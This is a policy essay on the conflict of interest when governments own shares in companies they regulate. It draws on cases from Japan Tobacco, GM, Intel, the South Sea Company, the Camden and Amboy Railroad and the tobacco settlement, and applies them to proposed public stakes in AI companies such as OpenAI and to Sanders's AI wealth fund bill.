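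Konisky and Teodoro mention privatisation as one possible remedy, but Indiana University's summary of their study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), quotes the caution that "it's not the only solution". Governments could also give public bodies more help and stronger reasons to comply.

### Japan Tobacco

State-owned companies make more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, so tobacco should be a good industry for studying the conflict. But researchers have mostly compared individual countries, and there is no statistical work on tobacco like that on telephones.

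In Japan, the Finance Ministry both oversees the state's stake in Japan Tobacco and regulates the company. By law the state must own at least a third of the company's voting shares. The finance minister approves the appointment of its directors and the retail prices of its cigarettes, according to Japan Tobacco's *Regulations and Key Laws* (2026). The ministry is also responsible for the main tobacco law, whose stated aims include public revenue and the healthy development of the industry. The ministry's dealings with the company are not public, according to the Global Tobacco Index, a campaigning index of industry influence. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, describe the tobacco industry's efforts to keep selling in Japan and China as "shadowy dialogues between government officials".

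Japanese tobacco policy is weak in several of the ways you would expect from the government's conflict of interest. Japan has signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, but it still doesn't require picture warnings on packets and has no full legal ban on advertising. But parliament tightened the rules on smoking in public places in 2018, and the government has since made the written warnings larger.

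Ownership may not be the main cause of Japan's weak tobacco regulation. Tobacco taxes bring in about ¥2 trillion a year, many times what the state earns in dividends from Japan Tobacco, which gives the Finance Ministry a reason to protect cigarette sales. The law also obliges Japan Tobacco to buy growers' entire usable crop, so tobacco farmers have their own reasons to resist strict rules. Both interests would remain if the state sold its shares.

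China and Thailand both own their tobacco monopolies. In China, the ministry that oversees the monopoly also leads implementation of the tobacco treaty, and progress has been slow. In Thailand, the Finance Ministry runs the monopoly, but smoking policy is made by a committee that the Health Ministry chairs and that by law excludes anyone from a ministry with a conflict of interest. Thailand has some of the strongest tobacco controls in the world. Two countries are weak evidence, but like the telephone study, they suggest that a regulator's independence matters more than ownership alone.

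Private ownership is not obviously better for public health. The Examination reports that cigarette consumption boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their cigarette monopolies without effective tobacco laws. Private companies advertised more and lobbied harder. A government that hesitates to regulate its own company may also hesitate to regulate a private one.

### General Motors

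The US government took about 61% of General Motors (GM) in the company's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM's compensation fund eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths.

The timing made people suspicious. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that journalists had put the question to Attorney General Eric Holder. An opinion article in The Federalist, *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars* (2014), pointed out that nothing had been done about the switch in five years of government ownership.

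The history before 2009 counts against the suspicion that the regulator went easy on GM because the government owned shares in it. A panel at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decides every two weeks which possible defects to investigate, and it records its reasons when it declines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. In 2007, when GM was entirely private, staff proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in some of its cars, and the panel turned them down. The agency looked at the problem again in 2010, when the government was GM's majority owner, and took no action. Since the agency made the same mistake under both kinds of ownership, something else was probably to blame. GM later admitted hiding the defect from the agency from 2012 until the recall, much as Boeing's pilots hid the facts about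 MCAS.

Government ownership of GM may still have made the agency a little slower in 2010. Some people also noticed that the agency imposed record fines on Toyota, GM's competitor, that year. But Toyota had been late in reporting serious defects, so the fines are easy to justify without any favour to GM. A good test would compare how often the agency investigated GM, Ford and Toyota, for a given number of complaints, before, during and after the years of government ownership. Nobody seems to have published one. Until somebody does, the timing in the GM case is suspicious, but there is a better explanation than favouritism.

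### How the government got its Intel shares

Intel is the closest precedent for a US government stake in a frontier AI company. In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the Oval Office on 11 August. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce a deal that Friday.

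These words come from Intel's notes of the call, which a shareholder's lawsuit made public. WIRED first reported the documents, and Stan (2026) summarises them in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's goodwill could be, for instance in winning customers. According to the minutes, the directors found the terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", but they approved the deal two days later.

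The government paid with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. In return it got a 9.9% stake, made up of 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about 17% below the market price. Trump boasted that the country had paid nothing for the shares. Intel announced that the stake was passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and that the government had agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

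The shareholder, Richard Paisner, accuses the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Whoever is right, the documents show an official offering the administration's goodwill as part of the deal, and that goodwill would be worth little if the government treated companies it partly owns the same as any others.

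### What the government then did for Intel

The government made its most concrete concession in the deal itself. Intel was originally due to receive its grants as it reached certain stages in building its factories. The new agreement dropped those milestones, which were the government's main way to withhold money if construction fell behind. It kept some restrictions, such as a ban on using the grants to buy back shares. This looks like leniency in exchange for equity, though the milestones were terms of a subsidy, not safety rules. The government may also have had an innocent reason to drop them, since Intel badly needed cash and might have missed them anyway.

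The government also seems to have helped Intel find customers. Lutnick's reported calls to technology executives, which Mallaby described, would fit Shapiro's hint about the value of the administration's support. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. The Federal Trade Commission, which reviews such investments for harm to competition, cleared the deal in December. The government therefore profited as a shareholder from an approval by one of its own agencies. This is a conflict between its roles as owner and regulator, but the commission would probably have cleared the purchase of a few per cent of a struggling chipmaker anyway. Nvidia had commercial reasons to invest, but it also needed export licences from Lutnick's department.

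Intel's share price has moved too much to settle the matter. It closed at a record $140.94 on 22 June 2026, which made the government's shares worth about $61 billion. By 6 November the price had dropped to $56.28 and the stake to about $24 billion, still 2.75 times what the government paid (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Arm and Marvell also set records that June, then fell 60% and 55%. They should not have risen so much if Washington's support had caused most of Intel's rise. Intel's data-centre revenue also grew 78% in its latest quarter. Enthusiasm for AI explains most of this better than political favour does, although the government's backing may have helped Intel survive long enough to benefit.

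Intel is thus better evidence that a government promotes a company it partly owns than that it regulates the company gently. Promotion can also harm the public, if it pushes customers towards a worse product or hurts a better competitor. President Trump clearly follows Intel's share price. On 2 July, the day the Financial Times reported OpenAI's 5% proposal, he said on television that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". The gain had never been more than about $52 billion. A Commerce Department official considering a rule that would hurt Intel would know that the president cares about the value of those shares.

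### What a strict rule would cost the owner

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would have the same incentive. The company was valued at $852 billion in March. If a new safety rule reduced that value by 10%, or $85.2 billion, the government would lose $4.26 billion on its shares.

That is very little for the US government as a whole, less than 0.1% of a year's federal revenue or about $12.50 for each American. If the rule would prevent $100 billion of harm, a government that counted all of that harm would adopt the rule whether or not it owned the shares.

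Officials may not count all of the prevented harm, however. The harm might be an accident ten years later or never, while the share price falls as soon as the rule is announced. Suppose officials give the prevented harm only 4% of its true weight, because most of it would happen after they left office. They then see a benefit of $4 billion and a loss of $4.26 billion, and they reject a rule they would have adopted without the shares. A small stake can therefore change the decision when officials already care too little about the harm, which is common in the regulation of rare disasters.

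The loss would also seem much larger to some officials than to others. A public wealth fund that held only OpenAI shares would lose a tenth of its assets because of the rule, and its managers would face complaints from people who expected a dividend. At the Minerals Management Service, too, income that was trivial to the government as a whole competed with safety.

### Whether the profit tax already creates the same conflict

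Someone might object that a 5% stake hardly changes anything, because the US government already takes a share of every company's profits through its 21% tax. If a company's future profits are worth $100 today and are all taxed at the full rate, the government will get $21 and the owners $79, so the government's claim is worth 21/79, or about 27%, of what the owners have. For a company with shares worth $852 billion, that claim would be worth about $226 billion. The rule that cost the 5% shareholder $4.26 billion would cost the government about $22.6 billion in taxes, more than five times as much.

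This is a good objection to the claim that a stake would give the government its first financial interest in AI. In the idealised case, the stake adds only about a fifth to the government's existing interest. But real companies pay less tax than the idealised case assumes, because they have deductions and foreign profits. OpenAI is still losing money and can set its losses against later profits, so it may not pay much of this tax for years. A stake would also draw more attention than tax revenue, because the shares would rise and fall every trading day and presidents don't publicly celebrate one company's tax payments.

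More importantly, the tax covers all companies alike, while a stake gives the government a reason to favour the companies it holds shares in. Suppose a rule made OpenAI open its platform to competitors on fair terms, and this moved $20 billion of value from OpenAI's owners to the competitors' owners. If all the companies pay the same tax rate, the government loses about $5.3 billion in taxes from OpenAI and gains the same amount from the competitors, so it has no financial reason to oppose the rule. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and no shares in the competitors, it would lose $1 billion. European governments were in this position when they owned a telephone company and regulated what its rivals paid.

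The tax also gives the government an interest in businesses that AI might harm. If careless AI agents keep breaking into banks and private hospitals, those businesses will earn less and pay less tax. A fund that holds only AI shares has no such losses to weigh against its gains. American states have a similarly narrow interest in the cigarette companies that pay them settlement money.

OpenAI's suggestion that every leading AI company give up 5% of its shares would remove the government's reason to favour one of them over another. It would not help a new company outside the group, or the developers of free, open models, whose success would reduce the value of the fund's holdings. If the fund owned shares across the whole stock market, the government would have much less reason to protect AI companies from the rest of the economy, though it would still prefer listed companies to unlisted ones.

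### Whether ownership brings information and control

Some people think public ownership could make regulation easier. An owner can appoint a company's managers and ask them for information or changes, whereas a regulator has to find out what the company is hiding and then force it to change, often through the courts. Several Nordic countries own the shops that sell most alcohol and run them partly to limit the harm from drinking. On this view, a state that owned an AI developer could tell it to delay a dangerous model without negotiating or suing.

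This argument has some merit when the state owns the whole company and gives it a clear public purpose, but a 5% stake doesn't provide that kind of control. Even if the shares carried votes, the government would be one of several large shareholders and could win only with the support of others. The Intel stake is nearly twice as large and carries votes, but the government has promised to cast most of them as the board wishes.

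A small stake would not give the government much information either. Shareholders in a Delaware company such as OpenAI can ask to see certain records, including board minutes, if they have a proper reason. Those records might show that directors had discussed a safety problem, but the right to see them would not include a right to test an unreleased model. Government testers already get that access through the voluntary framework, and Congress could make it compulsory without the government buying any shares.

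Trump demanded Tan's resignation before the government owned any of Intel. His influence over the company came from the powers of his office, and the passive shares the government later acquired added a financial interest but little control. In 2025 the government made roughly the opposite arrangement with U.S. Steel. It took a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as closing certain factories but gives it no claim on the profits. A president could misuse that veto to reward allies or save jobs in a politically important state. But the government loses nothing on a golden share when the company's value falls, so the share doesn't create the financial conflict of interest that a non-voting stake does.

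### Keeping the owner apart from the regulator

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has published guidelines on state-owned companies since 2005 and last revised them in 2024. They recommend that the part of government that owns a company be clearly separate from the parts that regulate its market. Under the guidelines, a single body should preferably hold the state's shares. It should publish its aims, report to the legislature and leave daily management to the company. State-owned companies should obey the same laws as private ones, and competitors who think the state has favoured its own company should be able to complain to an impartial court.

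The guidelines are not binding and mainly concern companies that a state controls, so they might not cover a passive 5% stake. Their advice is still relevant, because a government can lose money on shares that give it no control. The United States has not followed this advice with Intel. The Commerce Department negotiated for the shares and holds them. It also decides on export licences for chips, imposed the controls on Anthropic's models and runs the centre that tests new models. If it also held 5% of OpenAI, the department would lose money when its officials delayed one of the company's models.

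Moving the shares to the Treasury or a separate fund would be an easy improvement, and Thailand's tobacco committee suggests that separating ownership from regulation can work. The change would help less in Washington if the president could still dismiss the heads of both the fund and the testing centre. Edwards and Waverman rated a regulator as more independent if it had fixed terms, a reliable budget and a legislature that helped choose its members, and they estimated that such features could remove most of the owner's advantage. Only Congress could give the American testing centre that kind of independence.

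## Companies that paid governments for protection

Intel's partnership with the US government is too recent to show what such arrangements do over decades, but four well-known older ones have ended. In each, a company gave a government money, shares or other concessions and received protection from competitors or the courts.

A company can pay the treasury on public terms or privately give something to the officials who decide, and the South Sea Company did both. In New Jersey and in the states that settled with the tobacco companies, the most important payments were public, and officials still ended up protecting the companies that paid.

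### The South Sea Company

The British government set up the South Sea Company in 1711. People who held short-term government debt exchanged it for shares in the company, which received yearly interest from the government and a monopoly on British trade with Spanish America. Much of that trade was in enslaved people, and the company carried more than 34,000 Africans across the Atlantic. It made little money from trade.

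In early 1720 the South Sea Company's directors offered to take over about £31 million more of the public debt. Ministers liked the idea because much of this debt was high-rate annuities, which the government could not pay off early without the holders' consent. The Bank of England made a competing bid, but the company won by promising the government up to about £7.5 million and accepting a lower rate of interest from 1727.

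The company planned to raise the money through a rising share price. For every £100 of debt it took over, it could create stock with a face value of £100, so £1,000 of debt allowed it to create ten £100 shares. If each share sold for £200, the company could exchange five of them for the debt and sell the other five for £1,000. It made more on each exchange as the price rose, so ministers who wanted the £7.5 million also had a reason to hope for a higher price.

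Some of them also had a private reason. While Parliament was considering the bill, the company's cashier, Robert Knight, recorded sales of more than £500,000 of stock to ministers, courtiers and members of Parliament who paid nothing for it. They could "sell" the stock back later and keep any increase in the price. An official who received £10,000 of stock (100 shares) at £250 a share would make £15,000 if the price reached £400. John Aislabie, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who had presented the scheme to the House of Commons, received £20,000 of stock this way.

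Parliament passed the bill in April. In June it passed the Bubble Act, which restricted new companies competing with the South Sea Company for investors' money. The company's share price rose from about £130 in January to almost £1,000 in the summer, then dropped below £200 by December. The losers included late buyers and thousands of annuity holders who had given up a safe income for overpriced shares. The annuity holders had chosen to exchange, but they didn't know that some of the ministers recommending the scheme stood to profit from it.

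Knight fled abroad. In March 1721 the Commons expelled Aislabie and sent him to the Tower of London, though it acquitted Charles Stanhope, a Treasury official, by three votes. Parliament confiscated much of the directors' property to help the victims and released the company from most of its promised payment. The government kept its cheaper debt, and the company survived until 1853.

The bribes probably helped the bill pass, but it is hard to say how much. The company had also publicly outbid the Bank of England, which gave honest members a reason to vote for the bill.

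### The Camden and Amboy Railroad

New Jersey's deal with the Camden and Amboy Railroad is the closest precedent for OpenAI's proposed 5% stake, because the company gave the state shares. The legislature chartered the railway on 4 February 1830 to carry traffic across the state between New York and Philadelphia. According to *Woodward's chapter on canals and railroads* (2021), an online transcript of an old county history, the company would pay transit duties of 10 cents for each passenger and 15 cents for each ton of goods, in place of all other taxes. The duties would stop if the legislature authorised a competing line whose ends were within three miles of the company's own, and that line was built.

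A year later, the company gave the state a first batch of 1,000 shares, a tenth of its original stock, and let the state appoint a director. In return, the legislature banned any other railway within three miles of the line until 1839, the deadline for finishing it. If a competing railway between the two cities opened after that, the state would have to return the shares.

The railway soon combined with a canal company chartered on the same day. In March 1832 the "Joint Companies" gave the state another 1,000 shares, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Commonly Called the Joint Companies*. This time they received much stronger protection. Nobody could build a railway in New Jersey to compete for traffic between New York and Philadelphia without their consent while the charter lasted. The companies also guaranteed the state at least $30,000 a year from duties and dividends combined.

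Robert Stockton, the companies' chief strategist, recalled in *Defence of the System of Internal Improvements* (1864) that around 1830 the whole state government seldom cost more than $30,000 a year. If he was right, the companies had promised enough to cover all of it.

The payments grew with the traffic. The *Joint Committee's Report* on the state treasurer's accounts for 1855 records $132,538.75 from the Joint Companies, made up of $30,000 in dividends, about $99,000 in transit duties and a little bond interest. This was about 70% of the treasury's income, excluding a loan and the separate school fund, and more than the state's ordinary expenses of $126,021. The accounts list taxes on railways and licences for pedlars, but no general tax on residents.

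Private shareholders also did well. In *Speech of Hon. John M. Read* (1871), Read, one of the directors, recalled yearly dividends of 12% and later 10%, plus two large extra dividends.

Much of this money came from people who lived elsewhere. In 1848 citizens of Norwich, Connecticut, petitioned Congress about an 1837 New Jersey law. The law let the companies raise the $3 fare between New York and Philadelphia to $4 by day and $5 by night if they gave the state half of the increase. A night passenger paid an extra dollar to the company and another to New Jersey. The same law capped local fares at three cents a mile, a rate that would have made the whole journey only $2.70. The petition, now in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, was hostile, and its claim that the system cost outsiders more than $1 million a year looks like a guess. But travellers from Connecticut could not vote in New Jersey,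 and residents who could had little reason to end a system that kept their taxes low.

The state owned shares and had a director, but it still lacked a clear view of the business. In 1848 the publisher Henry Carey accused the companies of cheating the state by hiding profits. Two legislative commissions investigated, and one cleared the companies while the other found only careless bookkeeping, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *The State of Camden and Amboy*. The companies refused to show Carey their books, and the directors later ordered all the early records destroyed. Destroying them doesn't prove fraud, but an honest company would have had less reason to do it.

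The companies were also slow to make the line safer. They ran heavy traffic in both directions on a single track, and collisions were common. In 1854 they promised to build a second track while asking the legislature to extend their charter. They still had not built it the following year, when a train from Philadelphia met an express coming the other way and had to reverse towards a passing place nearly two miles back. Sinclair's *Railroad Accident at Burlington in 1855* describes how the reversing train hit a carriage at a crossing and left the rails, killing 24 people. The coroner's jury blamed both the carriage driver and the company. One of the three jurors who refused to sign the verdict owned shares in the railway.

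A few months later a committee of the legislature proposed a railway safety bill. Most of its sections required minor precautions, some of which the railways already took, but two limited what a company would have to pay victims, with a maximum of $5,000 for a death. Sinclair thinks the railways probably inspired the bill. Opponents delayed it until the session ended, so the legislature did not simply do as the companies wished. But the legislature also did not force them to hurry with the second track, which they finished only around the end of the Civil War.

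The effect of the state's income is hard to separate from the companies' other influence. The companies worked through the state's Democratic Party, helped to decide elections and controlled several newspapers. Stockton reputedly boasted that he carried the state in his "breeches pocket". In his own account, the companies had won their charters by argument alone and had bought their privilege for "a valuable consideration", as a tenant pays rent for land.

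Stockton also argued that nobody would have built the railway or the canal without protection from competition. The country had only two small railways in 1830, and Pennsylvania and Indiana later had to sacrifice public works built with borrowed money. This is a reasonable defence of the first ban, which protected the line while the company was building it, but a poor one of the charter extension in 1854, when the companies had been profitable for years.

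The bargain faced its hardest test during the Civil War, when troops and supplies got stuck in New Jersey. A New Jersey court had stopped a second line between New York and Philadelphia from carrying through traffic, and a committee of Congress proposed to legalise it. In *Message of Joel Parker, Governor of New Jersey, to the Legislature* (1864), the governor asked legislators to consider the dividends and duties the state might lose, but said the loss mattered little beside the state's sovereignty. Both houses protested to Congress the next day. Parker may have meant what he said, but the principle and the money both favoured the companies, so his message can't show which mattered more to him.

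The monopoly expired in 1869, and in 1871 the companies leased their property to the Pennsylvania Railroad for 999 years. In 1873 New Jersey passed a general law that opened the route to competitors. In 1875 voters approved constitutional amendments that limited special laws and banned state grants to corporations.

### AT&T and the Kingsbury Commitment

In 1913, AT&T made concessions to the government, but no payment, to avoid an antitrust case that might have broken it up. The company had been buying independent telephone companies and had acquired control of Western Union, the main telegraph company. In December, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, offering to sell the company's holding in Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying its competitors. The government accepted and dropped its challenge.

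The public benefited because the telegraph business had an independent owner again and customers of small telephone companies could call distant cities. But AT&T kept its local exchanges, its long-distance network and the company that made its equipment. It also didn't have to connect its local exchanges to a competitor's in the same town, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone still needed two telephones.

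Historians disagree about whether the settlement helped competition. Access to AT&T's long-distance lines made independent companies more valuable to their customers, which may have helped them survive. But it also gave them less reason to build a second national network together, which might have been the only serious threat to AT&T. The ban on buying competitors lasted only until 1921, when Congress allowed telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests.

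The public was better off than if the government had left AT&T alone, but may have been worse off than if the government had broken up the company in 1913 instead of agreeing to do so in 1982. However, many officials in the 1910s sincerely thought that one connected telephone system was better than two separate ones, and for callers it often was.

The treasury had no income from AT&T to protect, so revenue can't explain why the company's dominance lasted. AT&T's concessions also addressed the conduct the government had complained about. In this respect they were more like the new safety classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 than OpenAI's offer of shares.

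### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The other four states had settled separately. The states gave up their claims, and in return the companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to make yearly payments forever. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General put the total payments at about $206 billion through 2025.

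The companies raised cigarette prices to cover much of the cost, so smokers paid for a settlement in which they had no say. The settlement also let the companies reduce their payments to a state if they lost market share to competitors that had not signed, unless the state had passed a law requiring those competitors to set money aside as well. The states passed such laws and, like New Jersey, now had a financial reason to protect the companies that paid them.

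The payments also fall when people smoke less. Some states reduced that risk by selling bonds backed by the payments. A state that expected $100 million a year for 25 years could sell the right to that money for about $1.3 billion up front, if investors wanted a return of 6%. States including California, New Jersey and Wisconsin had sold such bonds by early 2003. If cigarette sales dropped faster than expected, the investors might take the loss. But the state had often spent the money by then, and a default on its bonds would still embarrass it.

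The states' dependence became obvious in March 2003, when an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the plaintiffs would be paid if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned that it might then be unable to make its April payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. The Herald-Standard's *Compromise may allow flow of billions in tobacco payments to states* reported that some states had already spent their share.

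In April, 37 attorneys general from states and territories asked Byron to set a bond that would not endanger the payments. They insisted they were protecting their citizens, not Philip Morris. They also asked for enough security to protect the smokers in Illinois. California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reports that they threatened to sue the company if it missed a payment. Their argument had some force, because a bankrupt Philip Morris might have paid neither the states nor the smokers. But officials whose states had sued over the harm from smoking were now asking a court to help a cigarette company that had just lost a fraud case.

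Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion a week later, and Philip Morris announced that it would pay the states on time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris' Appeal Bond*. CBS News quoted a spokesman for the president of the national association of attorneys general as saying, "This is good news for the states." An appeals court then ruled that the law required the full amount, and Byron restored the $12 billion bond in August. The Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. The same court threw out the judgment in 2005, so the smokers received nothing from it.

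The states' brief emphasised health programmes, and Washington's attorney general said that more than half of the year's settlement money went to public health. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complained in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that only 4% went to preventing smoking. Both figures could be right, since a state can spend the money on hospitals or children's medical care. But very little of it was going to help future smokers, the people the lawsuits were supposed to help most.

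Revenue did not decide every state's position. California stood to lose the most from a missed payment, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, but its attorney general did not sign the brief. However, California later capped appeal bonds for companies in the settlement at $150 million to protect the payments.

### How open payments create dependence

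Attorneys general had reason to worry about missing tobacco payments even without being bribed. Once a legislature has budgeted a company's money, losing it means cutting a programme or raising a tax, and voters will notice either one. An official who defends the payment may be honest and may even be doing what most residents want.

A company's payments can buy protection even when the government could easily replace them. New Jersey had almost 500,000 people in 1850, and *New Jersey (Hayward)*, a gazetteer entry from 1854, confirms that the state got most of its income from railways and canals. Replacing the $129,000 in duties and dividends it received in 1855 would have cost about 26 cents a person. Residents may well have lost more than that through the monopoly's high freight charges and slow trains, but few of them could work out how much, whereas they would have seen a new tax on a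 bill.

Laws against bribery do little about this problem. Parliament could expel Aislabie because he had secretly taken stock. But New Jersey's legislators had taken the railway's shares on behalf of the state, by a public vote, so there was nobody to prosecute. The state's remedy was to wait for the contract to expire and then change the general law.

Public terms made the bargain easier to attack. The petitioners from Connecticut could quote the monopoly clause to Congress, and anyone who read the treasurer's accounts could see how much the state received. South Sea investors learned about the ministers' stock only after the crash. If OpenAI's talks with the government had led to a private agreement, the public would have been more like those investors, unaware of the terms at least until the company had to disclose them.

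### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these governments was deciding whether a new product was too dangerous to release. New Jersey could regulate trains, and the Burlington accident shows that lives depended on how well it did so, but nobody asked it to decide whether railways should exist. Tobacco comes closest, because states could tax cigarettes heavily or ban smoking in restaurants, and their income from tobacco gave them a reason to hesitate. But cigarettes had been on sale for generations, and doctors had already measured the harm.

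Officials who review an unreleased AI model know much less about the danger than officials did in the old cases, and a single mistake could do more damage than a delay in building a second railroad track. These cases may therefore understate the harm a financial interest could do. But officials responsible for national security have strong reasons of their own to be strict, which New Jersey's treasurer lacked.

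A state that gets 70% of its income from one company has strong reason not to offend it, whereas the US government collects more than $5 trillion a year from many sources. OpenAI is losing money, so a 5% stake would probably pay no dividends for years, and the government could not come to rely on them. But the tobacco payments suggest that much smaller sums can still influence officials. California's $330.7 million was less than half a per cent of its general fund.

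Under the Camden and Amboy bargain, the state would lose its duties and its shares if it let in a competitor, and later it could not legally let one in. No report of OpenAI's proposal mentions a similar condition, and OpenAI wanted its main competitors to give up shares as well. If they all agreed, the result would look more like the tobacco settlement, with several large companies paying the government and newcomers outside the arrangement.

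If OpenAI gave the government shares without conditions, Congress would still be free to regulate the company, although the government would have a conflict of interest as both owner and regulator. If the agreement returned the shares to OpenAI whenever the government restricted its models, officials would be in much the same position as New Jersey's legislators in 1831.

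## Ways of sharing AI profits with the public

Public redistribution transfers wealth to the public under general rules. The payer owes it regardless of what the government does in return, just as a worker owes income tax whether or not the government repairs the roads. New Jersey, by contrast, would have had to return its railway shares if it had let in a competitor. The proposals for AI differ in what companies would hand over, who could make them pay, and whether the public's income would depend on how one company, the AI sector or the whole economy performs.

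### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would tax AI companies in shares until the government owned half of each. The bill would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. These include Nvidia, OpenAI and many much smaller companies.

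A company would have to pay with new shares, not existing ones. If it had 100 shares, it would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, as the centre-right think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?* This would halve every existing owner's stake. The Treasury would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so a founder whose special shares carried 80% of the votes would be left with 40%. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

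Companies that also have other businesses would have to split off their AI business within 90 days. Google's parent company would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which now depends on them.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Members could not own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

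The commission would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of a company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Because the commission would hold exactly half the votes, it could block a proposal but not pass one alone.

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that this could give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill doesn't guarantee these payments, because Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

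### The case for the bill and the objections

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from books, songs, computer code and conversations that belong to everyone, so everyone should share the proceeds. He also wants the public to have a say in how companies use the technology, including "the ability to slow it down". He wants voting shares because a cash tax would share the proceeds without giving the public that say.

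Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Sanders, by contrast, would take shares in private companies. The comparison with oil is weak as a legal claim, though governments can tax things they don't own. The argument from training data doesn't explain why only Americans should receive the money when people all over the world wrote the material, or why the share should be half, which is a political choice. It also may not cover companies that make cooling equipment or robots, since they may not have used any of the data.

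The bill's text also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of an AI wealth fund, but Anthropic had listed such funds among measures it was not yet ready to advocate. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told Sanders the public should have equity but that he couldn't support 50%. No other senator had officially cosponsored the bill when Sanders introduced it.

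American Action Forum mainly worries that politics would take over company boards. Suppliers might compete for the government's favour instead of offering a better product, and companies might use their government directors to lobby for barriers against newcomers. The commissioners' fixed terms would offer some protection. However, the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would write the lists of candidates, and for five of the seven seats they would only have to consult other legislators, including those from the other party. A party could hold at most four seats, which is still a majority. The Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

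The same commission would own half of every large competitor. American Action Forum overstates the legal problem when it calls common ownership generally illegal, since index funds already own shares in most competing companies. However, the commission would also appoint half of each company's directors, which index funds don't do. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competitors behave, but that seems hard to enforce when the directors it appoints all have the same goals. The ban could also prevent the commission from doing what Sanders wants. If two companies were racing to release a dangerous model, the commission would want both to wait, and a court might call that coordination.

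Another objection is that the tax would make it harder to raise money from new investors. Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax, so private owners and the fund have $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors and is worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion, and the new investors will want shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. OpenAI is losing money and often needs new investors, so this could hurt it more than the loss of control. It might borrow instead, which would make it more fragile.

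Companies might also move abroad. The bill would treat a relocated company as American if its old shareholders still held most of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept significant business there. It would exempt companies that do substantial business in their new country. These rules should stop a company from avoiding the bill by moving only its legal address. They would do less about engineers who leave to start a new company in London, because the United States could hardly force a British company to give it shares.

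Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids spending the fund's money on a rescue, but a later Congress could use other money or repeal the ban. It would at least be tempted to, because the government would own half of every large AI company.

### The funds in Alaska and Norway

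Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend their state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income would go into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and since 1982 it has paid nearly all residents a yearly dividend. The fund held more than $89 billion by 2026, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

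Under a 2018 law, legislators may draw about 5% of the fund's average value over five years, which they divide between dividends and the ordinary state budget. Five per cent of $89 billion would be about $6,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, though averaging makes the actual draw somewhat smaller. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including one-off help with energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Politics explains these swings better than the stock market does. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Sanders's payments would also depend on a yearly vote.

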